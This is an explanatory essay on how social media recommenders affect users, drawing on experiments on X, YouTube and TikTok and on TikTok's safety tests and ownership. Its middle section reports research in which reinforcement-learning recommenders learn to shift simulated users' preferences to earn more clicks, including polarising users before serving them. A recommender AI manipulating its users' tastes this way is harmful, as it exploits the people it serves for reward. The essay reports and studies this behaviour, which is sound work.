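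This could happen without anyone at TikTok giving mental health a special weight. People who are struggling may stop for these videos even when they would rather not, and a model that predicts viewing time will learn that they stop. In that case the videos keep appearing partly because of how viewers behave, and a test account that swiped past every one might soon stop seeing them. Only real users' histories could have revealed the pattern, but they can't separate TikTok's contribution from that of its users.

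### Switching the ranking off, and on

The largest early experiment on people took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Academics working with Meta moved randomly chosen users from the ranked feed to a chronological one, and published the results in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) summarises those results as showing that the switch substantially changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. According to Milli and colleagues, the academics measured those attitudes between two weeks and three months after the experiment began.

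Researchers have since disputed what this result means, because Facebook made emergency changes to its ranking during the experiment. If those changes made the ranked feed less harmful than usual, the experiment may have missed harm that ordinary ranking does. Its comparison with the chronological feed would still be valid for those weeks, but would be a weaker guide to Facebook at other times.

Even if Facebook had changed nothing, the experiment would have another limit. As with any A/B test, publishers and parties keep writing for the feed that everyone else has, so the chronological group still sees posts designed for the ranked one. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 experiment. The experiment measures the effect on a person of leaving the ranked feed, which may be much smaller than the effect of Facebook abolishing it.

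Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning a ranked feed off is also a poor test of the effects of turning it on. In the summer of 2023, they ran an experiment on X without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could test the effects of switching in both directions.

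| Outcome | Chronological users moved to ranked feed | Ranked-feed users moved to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Give priority to issues Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Call investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lack a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follow at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

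The figures are differences in percentage points from similar people who stayed on the same feed. All the effects of switching the ranking on are statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off are. On all the policy and current events questions combined, people who moved to the ranked feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. People who moved off it were part of a sample three times as large, so a reversal of that size would have been easy to detect.

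The accounts people follow may explain the difference. X's ranking showed conservative posts about 20% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts from news organisations 58% less often. People who were new to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists. By the end of the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who leave the ranked feed still follow the accounts they found there, so much of its influence remains.

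If the same thing happens on Facebook, the 2020 experiment could have found no effect even though the ranked feed had already changed people's views. This is only a possible explanation, because nobody has tested switching the ranking on for Facebook users. People who had chosen X's chronological feed may also differ from everyone else, for example by wanting more control, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues checked that age, education and similar traits did not account for the result, but they can't rule out differences in personality.

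The direction of the effect is specific to X in 2023, with the owner and content it had then. Neither switch changed how people felt about the two parties, which party they supported or how satisfied they were with their lives. More generally, the experiment shows that a ranked feed can change opinions on current issues within two months, and that the change can persist after people go back to a chronological feed.

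### Feeds that researchers rearranged themselves

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes the whole feed at once, including how much news and entertainment people see. A browser extension can instead move one kind of post up or down while leaving the platform's choice of posts mostly unchanged.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 people on X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms. For ten days, some participants saw fewer of these posts and others saw more. The change in exposure shifted their feelings towards the other party by about two points on a scale from 0 to 100, with similar effects for Democrats and Republicans. People who saw more hostile posts also reported more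 anger and sadness, while those who saw fewer spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, according to The Decoder.

Users became slightly less hostile, but X also lost a little engagement. Facebook's staff faced the same trade-off on a larger scale when they wanted to reduce divisive posts. The two-point change was modest, but the experiment lasted only ten days, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have grown over a year or faded once people got used to the new feed.

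In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a much longer test around the same election. They assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which changed their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for six months. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100.

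The new rankings reduced active time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12 seconds, and increased it on X by 19 seconds. Stray and colleagues take this as evidence that a platform can reduce polarisation without giving up its business model. The figures support that for changes this mild, but they don't show that a platform could cut hostility by ten times as much with equally little effect on active time.

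The same experiment found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and participants reported more negative experiences on social media. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so people who mostly used a phone saw little of the new ranking. The published effect is also an average over five algorithms, so one of them may have worked well while another did nothing.

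### The dispute over radicalisation on YouTube

Research summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. Journalists and researchers had suspected for years that YouTube's recommender led people step by step from ordinary videos to extremist ones. This was plausible because a system that rewards long viewing might well recommend more extreme videos if they hold people's attention longer. But a person who watches a mild political video and later an extreme one may have searched for the second video rather than followed a recommendation.

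To separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices, researchers in a 2024 PNAS study used "counterfactual bots" to estimate what the viewer would have watched by following the recommendations alone. One bot replays everything a real person watched. Another starts with the same history, then stops copying the person and follows YouTube's recommendations by a fixed rule. If the real person goes on to watch more partisan videos than the second bot, something other than the recommendations must account for the extra ones.

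On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people did. In *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, Brown (2024) reports that Manoel Ribeiro, one of the researchers, said someone who followed the algorithm at random would "probably" consume less radical content than they typically do.

Brown's title is true of the average viewer in the study, who was recommended milder videos than they chose. But people don't follow recommendations at random. If one suggestion in twenty is extreme, a bot that picks at random will usually miss it, while a viewer already drawn to such videos may click on it every time. The study shows that viewers' choices matter a great deal, but it doesn't rule out a role for the recommender, which offers the videos they choose from. Recent audits also can't establish what YouTube recommended when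 the worry first arose, because the company has since changed the system, for example by demoting borderline videos.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether watching recommended videos changes what people believe. They ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a website that looked like YouTube. It used real videos and real recommendations, but the researchers could tilt the recommendations towards one side or balance them. Participants chose freely among the videos offered, so the experiment kept the feedback loop between choices and recommendations.

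Liu and colleagues report that more partisan recommendations had no detectable short-term polarising effect on people's attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes before answering questions about their views, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are good evidence that an evening of slanted suggestions does not change an ordinary person's politics. They provide little evidence about someone who watches for two hours a day for three years, and the results from X suggest that seven weeks can be enough to change some opinions.

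The evidence therefore counts against the strongest early claim, that YouTube routinely turns moderate viewers into extremists. It counts much less against the claim that recommendations help a few already interested people go further. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes researchers who warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage across so many users and so much time.

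### How a small average can hide serious harm

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed makes one user in a thousand much more distressed, by two standard deviations, and has no effect on anyone else. Average distress then rises by 0.002 standard deviations. An experiment with 5,000 people can reliably detect an average change of about 0.08, which is forty times as large. Researchers would need about eight million participants to detect a change of 0.002. But Paul puts the number of Americans who regularly use YouTube at 247 million, so one in a thousand would be 247,000 people.

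A feed may also have no average effect on well-being because it comforts some lonely people and makes others feel worse. Stray and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on well-being, which is good evidence that these changes to the feed did not make most people much happier or unhappier. These results can't exclude serious effects on a small group, and Gauthier and colleagues say that their sample was too small to compare groups of users reliably. The results don't show that such a group exists either, and showing that would require evidence from the people in it.

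Researchers can make rare harm easier to find by counting serious cases instead of averaging everyone's answers. If 1% of users would be in severe distress anyway and the feed raises this to 1.1%, an experiment with about 330,000 people would probably detect the rise. Studying the users most at risk would make the harm easier still to find, and test accounts and viewing histories help to identify those users. After the Post's analysis, one obvious group is people whose feeds have filled up with mental health videos and who say they want fewer.

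The independent experiments described here all involved far fewer than 330,000 people, but platforms run larger ones. TikTok's long test of its safeguard against runs of similar videos was big enough to detect even a rare increase in distress, provided TikTok asked users how they felt as well as counting how often they came back.

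## Whether a recommender can learn to change its users

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks will change people's preferences so that they become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. Computing's *Social media* quotes him as saying in his BBC Reith Lectures that the algorithm learns how to modify "the user's mind" to maximise its reward. A feed may also fill up with angry posts without changing its users, by following reactions they already had.

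The argument needs three premises:

1. The system's reward depends on what the user does later, as well as on the next click.
2. Recommendations change what users like, and some of the resulting tastes earn more clicks than others.
3. Training can discover which recommendations have this effect and make them more frequent.

If all three hold, the system could learn to change its users without any engineer intending it, the same way it learns to recommend jazz to tennis fans.

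A system that maximises clicks, though, gains from users whose tastes are easy to satisfy, and those tastes may or may not be extreme. Predictability alone isn't enough, because a user who ignores every video is perfectly predictable but produces no clicks.

### A two-step example

To use invented numbers, suppose a system makes two recommendations to a user who has a 30% chance of clicking a football video and a 20% chance of clicking a political one. Seeing a political video, clicked or not, raises the user's chance of clicking the next political video to 45%. Football videos have no such effect.

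| First video | Chance of a click now | Best chance at the second step | Expected clicks in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Politics | 0.20 | 0.45 | **0.65** |

A system that maximises immediate clicks shows football twice, while one that maximises total clicks shows politics twice, because it loses 0.10 expected clicks at the first step but gains 0.15 at the second. With only two steps, showing politics yields more clicks if the first political video raises the chance of a click on the second above 40%. If 100 more recommendations follow and the new taste lasts, anything above 30.1% is enough.

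The same arithmetic would favour recommending a beginner's chess lesson that few people click at first but that gives some of them a lasting hobby. A change of taste isn't bad in itself, and total clicks don't show whether the user would welcome it.

Now suppose the user's chance of clicking politics is 35% from the start. Both systems show politics first, and the user's taste may change just as much. But the system that maximises immediate clicks would have shown politics even if the video had no effect on taste, so the change is a side effect that its training never rewarded.

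### What planning systems learn in simulations

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what the same training would have taught it to recommend if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

To see whether a system would learn this, the researchers simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. When a left-wing or right-wing user saw an item from the opposite side, they became more likely to click items from their own side. The researchers built in this effect because some studies had found that seeing opposing views can make people more partisan.

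The system was trained with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each choice. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist items. It then showed them mostly right-wing items, which they rarely clicked, and spent the second half showing them left-wing items after they had moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user, whose tastes it could not usefully change, items that user already liked. The system also used this strategy with simulated users that were not part of its training.

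A cruder system, which recommended at random for ten steps and then kept recommending whichever source had done best, earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy although a safer one did about as well. Since manipulation added little reward in this simulation, a company in the same position could forbid it and lose almost no reward.

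In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues try to predict such changes before a company launches a system. They train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, estimating each user's current preferences as an intermediate step. They then use it to simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

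The researchers tested this on simulated users who gradually adopt tastes that suit the content they expect to see. Users with some tastes choose less randomly than users with others, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. The table compares three recommenders. The first row shows engagement measured by users' tastes at the time. The other rows show the value of the same items measured by users' initial tastes and by the tastes they would have developed under a random feed.

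| Items valued by | Immediate engagement | Total engagement | Total engagement with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Starting tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The system that maximised total engagement achieved the most engagement by shifting users' tastes towards ones that suited the system. The users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Maximising immediate engagement shifted users' tastes in the same direction, but less far.

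The third system was also trained to choose items that users would have valued with their starting tastes and with the tastes they would have had under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalised planner, a drop that a company would not consider slight, but only 7.5% lower than with the system that maximised immediate engagement.

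A random feed is only a rough standard for how tastes would develop naturally, since it still depends on what people upload. These experiments also do not show how often real recommenders manipulate people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a planning system would act on its incentive, and Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed their simulated users to polarise. The results support the third premise by showing that a recommender can learn through training to exploit such an effect where one exists.

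### How selection can reward influence without planning

A company could also get this result from models that only predict the next click, if it keeps choosing between them by what users do later. In the two-step example, suppose staff compare two scoring formulas that differ slightly in the weight on comments. Both use one-step predictions. The old formula shows everyone football first and gets 0.60 clicks per user. The new one happens to put politics first for 10% of users, and so gets

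$$0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.605$$

An A/B test on enough people will detect the difference, and the company will launch the new formula. If each later round adds another 10% of users, everybody sees politics first after ten rounds. The staff only kept the version that did better over both steps, as a company does when it chooses by retention, and neither they nor the models planned to change anyone's taste.

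Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied a more automated form of selection. They point out that a system judged by how accurately it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict, either by changing them or by driving some of them away. A learner that optimises only its immediate reward normally has no incentive to influence its users in these ways, but a second process that selects among learners may create one.

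One of their tests is a simple game in which a learner that cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. A learner that counts only the present reward should never cooperate, and ordinary learners almost never did. The researchers then used population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. When the groups were large, the learners often cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier were now scoring well.

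They also simulated a news site where showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. These changes happened without selection too, because the researchers had built them into the simulation. Selection increased them only among learners that were more than 60% accurate.

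The experiments didn't include A/B tests, in which a company compares fewer versions over longer periods and staff can examine a version before launching it. These differences probably weaken the effect. But an A/B test usually keeps each user on one version, so that version gets credit for any change its earlier recommendations caused in that user.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove this credit by rotating the learners, so that the later reward from one learner's actions went to another. This worked well in the simple games but not in the news simulation. A platform could similarly reassign users to a random version of its recommender every day, but then it could no longer tell which version made people come back.

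Retraining can have a similar effect even without a choice between versions. In the cooperation game, one type of learner that ignored the future still cooperated most of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after it had cooperated, when rewards were high whichever action it took next. It mistakenly attributed part of those rewards to its present action. A recommender that retrains on its own data could make the same mistake if it shows political videos mainly to people whose interest in politics it has already raised.

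### How far ahead real systems plan

Most of the ranking models that the platforms have described predict reactions to one item at a time. Carroll and colleagues write that recommenders have traditionally aimed at users' current desires, but are increasingly trained for long-term engagement. In its published tests, YouTube's reinforcement learning system counted rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Over that period, the system can be rewarded for starting someone on a series, but not for a change in political outlook that takes weeks.

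Kasirzadeh and Evans say that Facebook has also begun to use reinforcement learning. Judging by their titles, the two Facebook papers they cite are about a general software platform and how often to deliver a product to users, so they provide little evidence of how the company ranks its feed.

Tuning probably has the longest time horizon, since staff judge changes by whether users return over weeks or months. If the platforms' systems have learned to change users, they therefore seem more likely to have done so through selection between versions than through a single model that plans how to change a user. Selection would also involve staff more directly in the outcome, because they choose the metric and approve the launch.

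### Whether users change enough

Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ranked feed changed people's opinions on current issues within seven weeks, which supports the premise that recommendations can influence users. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that views on current issues may shift faster than deeper political identities. The researchers did not test whether the new opinions made anyone more profitable to X, or whether X's system had learned to produce them.

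A much larger experiment found less influence. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) worked with an Indian platform that resembles TikTok to replace the personalised feed with randomly chosen posts for two million users, while six million others kept the old feed. Over a month, people with the random feed saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, meaning abusive political posts that attack India's Muslim minority. But they became 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they did see, and a survey found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. Kalra concludes that users' online behaviour is "largely immalleable".

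That conclusion is a little too strong. The survey could rule out changes of about five percentage points, but some of the shifts on X were about that size. The experiment also switched personalisation off, whereas the changes in opinion on X came from switching the ranking on.

The random feed cut time spent on the platform by 35%, so much of the value of personalisation seems to come from matching users' existing tastes. A system trained on engagement will learn this matching first because the reward is large and immediate, whereas any reward for changing tastes comes later and is harder to trace to a particular recommendation. Even so, an A/B test on millions of people could detect a small gain per user from changing tastes.

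### Telling learned influence from habit

If someone watches more celebrity videos each month, the person may have changed, or the system may have detected a taste they already had. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes how one of China's largest short-video platforms spent a week in 2022 promoting short clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The platform raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of users, and stopped for each user once they had received one.

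Late-night use rose by 14.75% among these users and total use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues argue that the system had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to learn that they liked them. It learned this from their reactions to the clips and then recommended more celebrity content. The platform had meant the campaign to reduce late-night use, so nobody had planned this influence. The effect is surprisingly large for at most one promoted clip per person, and a repeat of the test on another platform would be useful.

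The clips could also have given some viewers a new interest in celebrities, which would produce much the same viewing records. To tell the two explanations apart, a platform could later offer both groups the same videos, chosen without using their histories. If the people who had received the clips still picked more celebrity videos, their tastes had changed, whereas similar choices by both groups would mean the model had changed.

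Proof that users' tastes had changed wouldn't show that the recommender had learned to change them. The best sign would be that it repeatedly shows certain users items with a lower predicted immediate reward, then receives higher rewards once their tastes have shifted. Random exploration also shows people lower-scoring items, but it doesn't target users whose tastes will shift in ways that raise later rewards. The platform could then retrain the recommender to count only immediate rewards. If the pattern disappeared, the later rewards had probably caused it.

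Only a platform has the data for such a test. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate users' preferences in practice. The experiments on X and in India and China measure how feeds affect users, but none compares a recommender that plans ahead with one that doesn't. Simulations can make that comparison, but they depend on assumptions that may not hold for real users, as *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes.

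### Users who already want two things

People can also spend hours on a feed and regret it without any change in what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may want more, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self still wants to continue with probability $q$. The impulsive self reaches for the next item with probability $p$, whether or not the considered self has had enough. An item is worth $v$ on average to the considered self until that point and nothing afterwards, and each item costs $W$, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items $T$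 and the expected net benefit $S$ are

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants, and the second covers the part where the user can't stop. Take $v = 2$ and $W = 1$:

| Content | $q$ | $p$ | Items watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
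| Some pull | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Longer-lasting interest, no pull | 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In the last two rows, the user watches 20 items, but the visit is worth nothing to the user in one row and 20 in the other. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell them apart, even if it wants to make users happy. If it keeps increasing the pull after the benefit reaches zero, the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this may be why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

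Content with a stronger pull may also be more enjoyable, so the model doesn't imply that every impulse is harmful. It also assumes that the considered self's wishes are what the person really wants, which is a judgement about people rather than something the researchers measured.

This explanation fits complaints about feeds better than Russell's does. The TikTok users who kept getting mental health videos said they wanted fewer, whereas people whose preferences had shifted to match the feed would presumably be content with it. Surveys can therefore help a platform find users whose impulses and wishes conflict. They would be much less useful for detecting the change Russell describes, because users whose tastes the system had changed would rate its recommendations highly.

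## What staff and users can change after launch

If a feed keeps a user watching against their own wishes, both the company and the user can still change it. Staff can alter the scoring formula, retrain the models or add rules that override them. Users can change the data the system has about them, and sometimes they can switch to a feed that doesn't use that data.

### Weights, retraining and rollback

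The table lists the main controls staff have. The times are rough estimates based on how such systems work, because the platforms don't publish their own.

| Control | Time to take effect | What it changes | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weight | Minutes | The rank of every item, through one predicted event | Ignores what the item is about |
| Retraining | Hours to weeks | Potentially every prediction | Staff learn the effect only by testing |
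| Rollback | Minutes to hours | The whole model | Doesn't undo what users did in the meantime |
| Filter or demotion | Minutes, if a model can already recognise the items | Items that a person or model has marked | Misses whatever nobody has marked |
| Dispersion | The next time a feed loads | The mix of similar items | Depends on recognising similarity |
| Heating | Minutes | One chosen video | Practical for only a few videos |

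Because the scoring formula is separate from the models, staff can change a weight and the next feed will use it. But the change affects every post that provokes the weighted reaction. When Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, a post exposing a corrupt mayor lost points for the same reason as a false claim about vaccines. To limit a change to one subject, as Facebook did for civic and health posts, a company needs a model that can identify posts on that subject.

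A rollback replaces a new model with a stored copy of the old one, which restores the old parameters but not users' earlier histories. The old model then makes its predictions from what people watched under the new one, and people still follow the accounts they found while it was running.

### Filters and demotions

A filter keeps an item out of recommendations entirely, while a demotion only lowers its score. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting a fake cure for a serious illness. It expected the change to affect less than 1% of its videos. In December it said that more than 30 changes had reduced the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations by 70% on average. The figure excludes recommendations of channels that people subscribe to.

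The figure is hard to check from outside YouTube. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people spend 100 hours on borderline videos and that YouTube's model identifies the videos behind 80 of those hours. If demotion cuts the 80 hours to 24, viewing of the identified videos falls by 70%, but total borderline viewing falls from 100 hours to 44, or by 56%. If YouTube measures its success with the same model that it uses to demote videos, it will find the 70% fall and miss the 20 hours spent on videos the model didn't identify.

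Demotion also affects many harmless videos, because they vastly outnumber borderline ones. If 0.5% of YouTube's 20 million new videos a day are borderline, or 100,000, a model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest will demote 90,000 borderline videos and 199,000 harmless ones. Staff can reduce the number of harmless videos demoted by raising the threshold for flagging, but the model will then miss more borderline ones.

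A demoted video stays on the site, where people can still reach it through search, subscriptions and links. Many viewers of extreme channels arrive that way, so demotion can do little to stop them watching.

### Facebook's emergency measures

For the 2020 American election, Facebook prepared temporary changes that its staff called "break glass" measures. After the vote, the company gave more weight to an internal score for the quality of news publishers. The New York Times reported in November that large outlets such as CNN and NPR had become more visible and highly partisan pages less visible. Some employees asked whether the company could keep the calmer feed. Facebook said it had always meant the changes to be temporary, though it brought some measures back after the Capitol riot in January 2021.

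In a 2024 letter to the journal *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of untrustworthy sources in the news people saw fell by about a quarter while the measures were in force. They had no comparison group, and the supply of news changes a lot around an election, so the ranking may not explain all of the fall.

Facebook could act within days only because it already had the publisher scores and the models for recognising harmful posts. But keeping such a measure is a business decision, and the company had already refused to extend a change that lowered misinformation if it reduced interaction too much.

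### Videos that TikTok's staff pick by hand

TikTok employees sometimes choose individual videos to promote. Forbes reported in January 2023 that they could "heat" a video, pushing it into For You feeds until it reached a set number of views. According to an internal document, heated videos accounted for around 1–2% of daily views. TikTok replied that promoted videos made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people in the United States could approve them for American users.

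Both figures can be true, because one counts views and the other seems to count videos. If 0.002% of videos get 1% of the views, the average heated video gets about 500 times as many views as the average video. Forbes also reported that some employees had broken the rules by heating their own videos or those of people close to them.

Heating lets TikTok staff quickly boost a specific video that somebody has watched. It can make that video popular for a day, but it can't shape what a billion people see for the rest of their time in the app. Because staff can heat videos, TikTok can't truthfully say that viewers' behaviour alone decides which videos spread.

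### How dispersion works

In 2021, TikTok began testing dispersion, a technique to break up runs of similar videos. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* quotes the company's explanation that a subject such as sadness "may be fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters".

TikTok has not published its exact rule for limiting sad videos. In a simple version, the system ranks the videos as usual and then goes down the list, allowing, say, at most one sad video in any five. The first sad video keeps its place, and the second appears only after four videos about other things. Someone whose predicted reactions would fill 70% of the feed with sad videos then gets 20%. The rule doesn't change the predictions, so if TikTok switches it off, the share goes back to 70% at once.

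Removal rules don't limit how often a user sees distressing videos that are allowed. According to The Next Web, TikTok reviewed the 7,563 videos that Chase Nasca, a New York teenager, saw in the last two weeks of his life. Almost 10%, or about 750, broke TikTok's rules. Another 73%, or about 5,500, had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but were allowed. Perfect moderation would have removed the 750 but left the 5,500, which only a limit on repetition or a change to the ranking could have reduced.

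Dispersion depends on recognising what a video is about. A sad song, a joke about being lonely and a clip of someone crying can belong to the same run without sharing any words or sounds. Some of the signals in Nasca's case were ordinary. *Razkrili dokumente*, an article on the Slovenian news site 24ur, reports that many of his searches were about sport and comedy. He had also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness by popular musicians. According to the article, TikTok's reviewers thought the searches for those songs had probably set off the recommendations.

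### The users who did not get it

Nasca did not have this protection because his account was among the randomly chosen 10% that TikTok's long-running test kept on the old version.

In the August 2026 letter published by Senator Blackburn's office, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal allege that TikTok was "trying to put the price tag on safety", and that it presumably included minors on purpose. The sealed company document, as Bloomberg describes it, partly supports the first allegation, because it lists daily users among the things TikTok wanted to measure. The second allegation needs more evidence, because a random sample of all users will include teenagers unless someone removes them, so the document's account fits neglect as well as intent. TikTok could have excluded them, and the senators ask whether it considered doing so.

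They also ask whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, and what the test showed about the safeguard. The second question matters for judging dispersion. Comparing 15 million people with the rest should show clearly how far the rule reduced repetitive feeds, but outsiders have not seen that result.

Carville reports that TikTok told Bloomberg it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and pointed to its detection systems and enforcement teams. *Razkrili dokumente* reports that TikTok's lawyer told the senators the company could not currently hand over the document or answer in detail because of active court cases. Blumenthal called the reply insulting.

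New York's attorney general makes similar claims in an amended complaint that became public on 7 October. TikTok's review found that the company withheld a safeguard from Nasca's account and that his feed then filled with the kind of video the safeguard was meant to address. Biometric Update's *TikTok gave children placebo safety controls in undisclosed experiments, New York alleges* points out that these findings do not by themselves establish that the company caused his death.

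TikTok's reviewers noted that even a 1% comparison group would leave at least 1.8 million American users without the update. A company could reduce the risk further by stopping the test for any account whose feed passes a set level of distressing videos. This would make the results harder to interpret, because the people most affected would leave the group. It would also require the company to monitor the harm during the test.

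### Who controls TikTok's American recommender

A change of owner can give different people all of these controls at once. Congress intended something like this when it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. The law ruled out an "operational relationship" between ByteDance and the new owner, and Markey argues that the licence for the algorithm is such a relationship.

Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements* describes how the venture is owned and run. Silver Lake, Oracle and the investment company MGX each own 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, is one of seven directors. The venture decides moderation and safety policy for American users, which presumably covers many filters and demotions. TikTok's global business keeps advertising, marketing and e-commerce, and manages the connection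 between the American app and the rest of the world.

| Part of the system | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Code | ByteDance licenses the algorithm; the venture reviews the code with Oracle's help | Whether ByteDance supplied one copy or keeps updating and monitoring it |
| Data | Oracle's American cloud holds American users' data | What information about users or models goes back to ByteDance |
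| Learned parameters | The venture is to retrain the recommender on American data | Which models it retrains, and when |
| Objective and scoring weights | Nothing specific | Who sets them |

Fortune (2025) reported in September 2025 that TikTok's US venture would receive a licensed copy of the recommender. Reuters reported the same month that ByteDance would give up control of the algorithm. Oman Observer's *What is so special about TikTok's algorithm?* reported that by December Rush Doshi, who served on President Biden's National Security Council, still found it unclear whether the algorithm had changed hands or whether Oracle would only monitor it. Asia Tech Review's *TikTok US deal looks like a major win for ByteDance* concluded from the final terms that ByteDance keeps the source code.

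According to Tech Policy Press, retraining is meant to let the American company strip out controls that serve China's content laws. Retraining would remove a preference that the model had learned from data, provided the model did not learn it again from the new data, but it would not remove a rule written into the code. For example, if the code lowers the score of every video about Tibet after the model has made its predictions, it will still do so after the model is retrained.

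A code review might find that rule but could easily miss a learned preference. Even when reviewers find a rule, its purpose can be hard to judge. Markey quotes a Justice Department official's view that reviewing the code could not show that TikTok's features would serve "benign commercial ends, not malicious ones". For instance, the same code could give political videos a lower weight to please users or to hide criticism.

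The stored American data also reflect the old recommender's choices, because they record how Americans reacted to videos that ByteDance's system had chosen for them. If that system rarely showed videos on some subject, the data contain few reactions to them, and a new model trained on the data may also rarely show them. The venture could correct for this by first showing some users a wider range of videos, but it has not said that it will.

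Updates raise another problem. Markey imagines ByteDance sending a harmful change to the algorithm that looks like an urgent security fix. The venture would have to choose between installing it at once to protect users and taking time to review it properly. This hypothetical example shows why it matters whether the licence covers one copy of the code or continuing updates.

Project Texas, TikTok's earlier plan for the United States, relied on storing American data with Oracle. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that moving data doesn't change who controls the system that uses it. The joint venture goes further than Project Texas because it has outside owners and says it will train the model itself. It has not said whether it also sets the objective.

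Others have had little success in finding out. Senator Markey's office says that he also asked Oracle how many models the venture would retrain under its oversight. TikTok had agreed to send an official, apparently the venture's chief security officer, to a public discussion with a House committee in September. It withdrew, according to the House Select Committee on China's *TikTok Breaks Commitment to Publicly Answer Questions* (2026). The Select Committee's *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (2026) reports that TikTok gave unrelated litigation over child safety as the reason. Iowa has added the venture to its lawsuit against TikTok, which now includes allegations about Chinese access to data (Digital Policy Alert, *Iowa Attorney General amended case against TikTok*).

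### What users can tell the system

Users don't have access to the scoring formula or the models. Almost everything they can do adds or removes information about themselves.

Following an account has the clearest effect on Facebook, where friends and followed pages supply most of the candidate posts. On TikTok a follow is one signal among many, though an earlier audit found that follows and watch time had the greatest influence on the For You feed. Unfollowing someone won't stop the system from recommending strangers who make similar posts.

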